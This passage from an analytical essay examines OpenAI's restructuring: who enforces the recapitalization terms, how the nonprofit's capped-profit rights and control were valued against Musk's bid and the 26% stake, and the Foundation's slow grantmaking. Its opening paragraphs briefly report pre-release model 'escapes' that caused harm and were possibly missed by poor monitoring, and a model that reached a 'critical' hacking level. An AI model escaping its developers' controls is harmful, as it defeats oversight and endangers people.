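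Not For Private Gain now rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The incident is weak evidence for that charge, since poor monitoring could explain it even if no director put profit first. It is better evidence that halting releases is not enough, because these models caused harm before OpenAI released them. The committee also has authority to oversee development. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation, but by September it had not said whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes.

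OpenAI's Astra model is closer to the hypothetical case above. The company paused some training and testing as Astra approached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and by early September it was planning to release the model soon. OpenAI's safety framework called for an update before any model reached that level, but the company rated Astra "critical" without making one.

It is also doubtful whether the Foundation has the people to do this job. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and the Foundation still had no chief executive in September. At the trial, Taylor described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a lawyer's question about safety researchers, so this may not have been a full view of the nonprofit's role, but it sounds a lot like the division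 of labour in the December 2024 post.

The October 2025 terms gave OpenAI until 28 October 2026 to have a second director who, like Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. By early September 2026 it had not named one. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. With the deadline still ahead, Not For Private Gain listed the commitment as "to be determined".

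### Who can hold OpenAI to the terms

Musk's lawsuit could have settled whether OpenAI was entitled to restructure. One disputed question was whether his early donations had created an enforceable charitable trust. Bonta's office had refused in April 2025 to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, so he had to rely on his own claims. Those claims failed in May 2026 because he had filed them too late. The court did not rule on the merits, so OpenAI's victory does not show that the restructuring was lawful.

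Enforcement falls mainly to the attorneys general. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, senior PBC staff must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights. The state can hire experts to review these changes at the Foundation's expense. It has no veto, so it would presumably have to go to court within those 21 days to stop a change.

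Bracy, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition of nonprofits, unions and philanthropic groups, wrote in July 2026 that the California attorney general's office had confirmed, in response to a public records request, an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. Agencies often cite open investigations when they withhold documents, so the reply reveals little about what California suspects or how actively it is pursuing the matter.

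## What the nonprofit would be paid and what it would do

The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors but gave up its claim on profits above the caps in exchange for shares. The board had said the valuation would be fair, but it is hard to define "fair" because there was no market for anything like what the nonprofit owned.

### What a fair valuation had to price

Under the December plan the nonprofit would have given up its capped stake, its right to the profits left over once everyone else had reached their caps, and its control of the business. The capped stake was probably small. Reuters put it at about 2% in 2023, according to Not For Private Gain, and OpenAI has never published the figure.

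The right to leftover profits is much harder to value. Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA's nonprofit law programme, acknowledged this in an interview with 80,000 Hours before the board published its plan. She said that if Microsoft could collect 100 times its investment, OpenAI would have to make more than $1 trillion before the nonprofit got anything. The threshold may have been lower, since OpenAI had expected the caps to fall in later rounds. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had heard estimates from $200 billion to $1 trillion.

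Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* cites a tax filing in which OpenAI reported having no "controlled entities". Chan Loui took this to mean that the nonprofit had a right to at most half of future profits. On that basis alone, its share of a $157 billion company could not exceed $78.5 billion. But a single percentage describes the nonprofit's claim poorly, because its share of profits starts near zero and rises to 100% above the caps. Transformer wrote that even valuation experts could not tell whether the nonprofit was due closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

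Investors' behaviour suggests that the right was worth a good deal. Chan Loui pointed out that they would have had little reason to fight a cap they never expected to reach, though they may also have wanted simpler terms. They also could not claim that the caps had surprised them. Jill Horwitz, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told TIME that the 2019 operating agreement encouraged investors to "think of investments in the spirit of donations".

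### Why control is hard to price

Buyers often pay 20% to 40% extra for a controlling stake in an ordinary company. An early press figure for the nonprofit's stake was $37.5 billion, to which such a premium would add $7.5 billion to $15 billion. Chan Loui said the nonprofit's lawyers agreed that it should get such a premium. She and Horwitz told Transformer that the law required compensation for everything of value the nonprofit lost, including control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at the investment firm Hangar Management, saw no obligation to pay for control separately.

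The usual control premium measures what control is worth to someone who wants to make money. The nonprofit held control to guard against dangerous AI, which sometimes means turning money down. So investors might pay a lot to remove the nonprofit's control and still leave it worse off. To be fully compensated, it would need enough money to do as much for its mission from outside the company as it could from inside.

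Chan Loui doubted that any sum would be enough and called part of what the nonprofit was giving up "irreplaceable". Wiblin explained that foundations working on AI already struggle to give away more than a few billion dollars, and that much of the important work happens inside AI companies, where grants have little influence.

The best argument for a lower price is that the nonprofit could no longer use its control. It had $19 million in the bank and was up against the investors in a company valued at $157 billion. Chan Loui took this argument seriously and told Transformer that the best the nonprofit could hope for might be to "take the money and run". Still, the power to fire a chief executive is worth something, even though Sam Altman returned five days after the board fired him.

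OpenAI avoided much of this problem in May 2025 by leaving the nonprofit in control. The final price still had to compensate the nonprofit for losing direct authority over management, but mostly for losing the profits above the caps.

### A worked example

OpenAI has not disclosed the real caps, so this example uses hypothetical numbers. If investors put in $10 billion and can receive at most ten times that amount, they get the first $100 billion of proceeds and the nonprofit gets everything after that. The nonprofit eventually got 26% of the shares instead.

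| Total proceeds | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The nonprofit does better with ordinary shares below about $135 billion and with the cap above that, where the cap's advantage soon becomes very large.

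Nobody knows how much OpenAI will make, so a valuer has to weigh each outcome by its probability. If the only possibilities were $50 billion and $1 trillion, the old right would be worth more than the shares as long as the chance of $1 trillion was above roughly 2%. Wiblin made the same point with a more extreme example, in which a 1% chance of $100 trillion makes the nonprofit's claim worth about $1 trillion today.

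The example assumes the company makes the same amount either way, which the board would dispute. If the caps kept OpenAI from raising the money it needed, the nonprofit was swapping a large share of a smaller company for a small share of a larger one. That can be a good trade if the company grows enough. For a 26% stake to match the $900 billion in the bottom row, the company's total proceeds would have to reach about $3.5 trillion.

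The result also depends on whether the caps rise over time. If they rose by the reported 20% a year, the investors' $100 billion would become $619 billion after ten years, and the nonprofit would get $381 billion of the $1 trillion. After thirteen years, the nonprofit would get nothing. Outsiders cannot estimate even roughly what the nonprofit gave up without knowing the terms of the real caps.

### The first offers and Musk's bid

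In October 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI planned to give the nonprofit at least 25% of the new company, a stake then worth $37.5 billion, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. By January the figure had fallen to about $30 billion. Most would be in shares and the rest in cash, and the price was not final, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI struggles to price Microsoft stake in deal to become for-profit company* (2025), which reprinted a Financial Times story. Not For Private Gain calculates that $30 billion would be 19% of OpenAI at its October valuation, or 9% at the $340 billion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking.

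The directors setting this price oversaw both the charity giving up its rights and the business that would pay for them. A former employee told the Financial Times that the board "wants to pay as little cash as it can possibly justify". Chan Loui wondered "who's going to speak for the nonprofit", according to EMEA Tribune's *The hurdle to turning OpenAI into a for-profit company*. She thought that the newer directors had no financial conflict, unlike Altman, who then expected to receive equity.

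On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. In their letter, they said they expected to pay entirely in cash (Fortune, 2025). The board unanimously refused four days later. A charity's directors have no duty to accept the highest price, as another Fortune article (2025) explained, but turning down this offer would make it difficult to justify paying the nonprofit less.

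Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought that the board was "on perfectly solid footing" in refusing Musk's bid but that it could not ignore what the bid meant for the valuation (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*). Samuel Brunson, of Loyola University Chicago's law school, said that a legitimate bid "starts to look like the fair price of the assets" (Oman Observer, *What’s behind Elon Musk’s hostile bid for control of OpenAI*).

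There were reasons to doubt that the bid was legitimate in this sense. Much of Musk's wealth was in Tesla shares, and he had once tried to walk away from his offer for Twitter. His lawyers also said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped its conversion, which suggests he cared more about stopping the conversion than owning the company.

Musk was bidding for control, which the nonprofit would also have given up under the December plan, so his price is a reasonable benchmark for that plan, though not for a minority stake. On the reported figures, the nonprofit would have received less than a third of what Musk was offering.

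Musk's bid may also have unintentionally helped the nonprofit keep its control. According to Not For Private Gain, the Financial Times reported a week later that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover.

### The 26% stake and the warrant

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion, just above Musk's offer. When the recapitalization closed in October, the OpenAI Foundation received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

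The dollar amount had more than quadrupled since January, but the percentage was almost the same as the 25% in the first report a year earlier. Nearly all of the increase from $37.5 billion to $130 billion came from OpenAI's higher valuation. Over that year, the nonprofit had mainly gained the right to keep appointing the board, plus a warrant.

The warrant entitles the Foundation to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold by the end of 15 years. OpenAI says the Foundation will get more equity the further the price exceeds that mark. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of nearly 17% a year, which is ambitious but not absurd for a company that roughly tripled in value in a single year. Because Microsoft's stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's, OpenAI needs the warrant to support its claim that the Foundation is "positioned to be the single largest long-term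 beneficiary" of its success.

The warrant restores some of what the nonprofit lost when OpenAI removed the caps because, like its old claim on profits above them, the warrant pays off if OpenAI does very well. OpenAI did not say how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot tell how much it restores. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant would make the Foundation favour speed over caution when deciding whether to release a model. That risk is real, but if only the share price after 15 years counts, delaying a release by a few months should have little effect on the warrant's value.

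As a condition of not objecting, the Delaware Department of Justice also secured the Foundation's access to the company's research, models and employees for use in advancing the mission. This access could be valuable to a charity working on AI, but it is even harder to price than the warrant.

OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the Foundation's board, which approved the terms unanimously, but it does not name the advisers. In 2024, Chan Loui thought that Goldman Sachs was working for OpenAI and Morgan Stanley for Microsoft, though she was not certain. She hoped the nonprofit would have valuation experts separate from the company's. Besides the investment bank Moelis, Delaware hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Delaware's attorney general said that her review had covered whether the deal treated the nonprofit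 fairly, but when she announced the outcome, she did not say what the nonprofit's old rights were worth.

### Whether $167 billion was enough

In December 2026 The New York Times obtained a tax filing in which the Foundation valued its assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That makes it the richest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). About $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The rights are presumably the warrant, and if so, the filing gives a dollar value for something OpenAI had described only as "significant".

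The board's prediction that the nonprofit would be one of the best resourced in history has therefore come true, at least on paper, but this does not show that the exchange was fair. Someone who sells a $2 million house for $1 million gets a lot of money but has still made a bad deal. A higher valuation for OpenAI makes the Foundation's shares worth more, but it would also have increased the value of the right to profits above the caps.

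Some earlier conversions of US nonprofit health organisations into for-profit companies created very large foundations. Chan Loui said that Horwitz, who has studied these conversions, thinks a couple of the foundations should have received far more.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has repeated the mistake on a much larger scale. He argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he put the value transferred away from the nonprofit in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

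His estimate is plausible if OpenAI has a decent chance of being worth many trillions of dollars, as its leaders have often suggested. It is less convincing if the actual caps were high or rising fast. Part of the company's $500 billion valuation existed only because investors knew the caps would be removed, and it is not obvious that the nonprofit should get most of that value. OpenAI could settle much of this argument by publishing the old caps and the terms of the warrant.

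### The promised charity and the actual one

The December 2024 plan had named health care, education and science as areas for the nonprofit's work. When the recapitalization closed, OpenAI announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to two areas. One was health and curing diseases, including open health datasets and funding for scientists. The other was "technical solutions to AI resilience", which roughly means protecting society from AI's risks the way the cybersecurity industry protects computer networks. OpenAI gave no date by which the Foundation would spend the money.

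The new programme was closer to the mission than the old one and partly answered Jan Leike's complaint about the December plan. In 2026 the Foundation added community programmes and work on jobs and economic impact, which was another of Leike's concerns. Its four areas do not include AI governance, which Leike had also wanted the nonprofit to support.

Education is not one of them either, and now remains mainly in the community grants. Some of these grants pay for AI literacy and for training young people to work in technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The work on science is now mostly in the life sciences.

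The Foundation has been slow to hire and still lacks a chief executive. In March 2026 it named several leaders, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, and said it aimed to spend $1 billion that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026).

The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. Nearly all of this seems to have been a single set of community grants, worth $40.5 million, that it announced in December. Fortune (2026) reported that an advisory board including the labour leader Dolores Huerta had urged OpenAI to give its nonprofit much more money and to consult communities about how AI affects them. The Foundation gave another $9.5 million in June 2026 and planned to give $50 million more later that year, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026).

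In 2025, the Foundation gave away about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. That is a small amount, but it had owned the shares for only two months, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. Wiblin had warned about this problem in 2024, arguing that the nonprofit needed cash soon because grants to make AGI safer would do the most good before AGI arrived, and money it could not spend for ten years would come too late.

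Giving has since picked up. By early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reported. That roughly meets its target for the year if approved grants count, not just money paid out. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to fulfill its $25 billion pledge.

No law requires the Foundation to spend faster. American private foundations generally must pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that the Foundation is exempt because it still qualifies as a public charity.

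### Whether the giving serves the company

By January 2026 other charities were questioning the Foundation's independence, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI, and most of its directors' other duties are there too. Not For Private Gain gave two examples of how this could distort its grants. The Foundation might avoid funding safety research that could expose dangers in OpenAI's models, or it might respond to unemployment by paying for courses that teach people to use ChatGPT.

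The AI literacy grants are uncomfortably similar to the second example, although a course in AI literacy can also teach people when not to trust a chatbot. The health datasets are less concerning. OpenAI could use them to improve its models, but so could its competitors, since the Foundation has promised to make them open.

A spokesperson for the Foundation has said that it will use its holdings to support its mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity. The statement leaves open how the Foundation will choose grants when the mission and the company's interests conflict. OpenAI's fuller answer is that the two go together, because the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation has to give away. The company's success would increase the Foundation's budget, but the two could still conflict over a grant to researchers who might find that OpenAI's best-selling model is unsafe.

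Chan Loui said in 2024 that if the nonprofit were truly independent and had cash, it could decide that another company was more likely to develop AGI safely and fund that company instead. The Charter also promises to help a safety-conscious rival. It is hard to imagine the Foundation funding a rival while most of its directors also sit on OpenAI's board.
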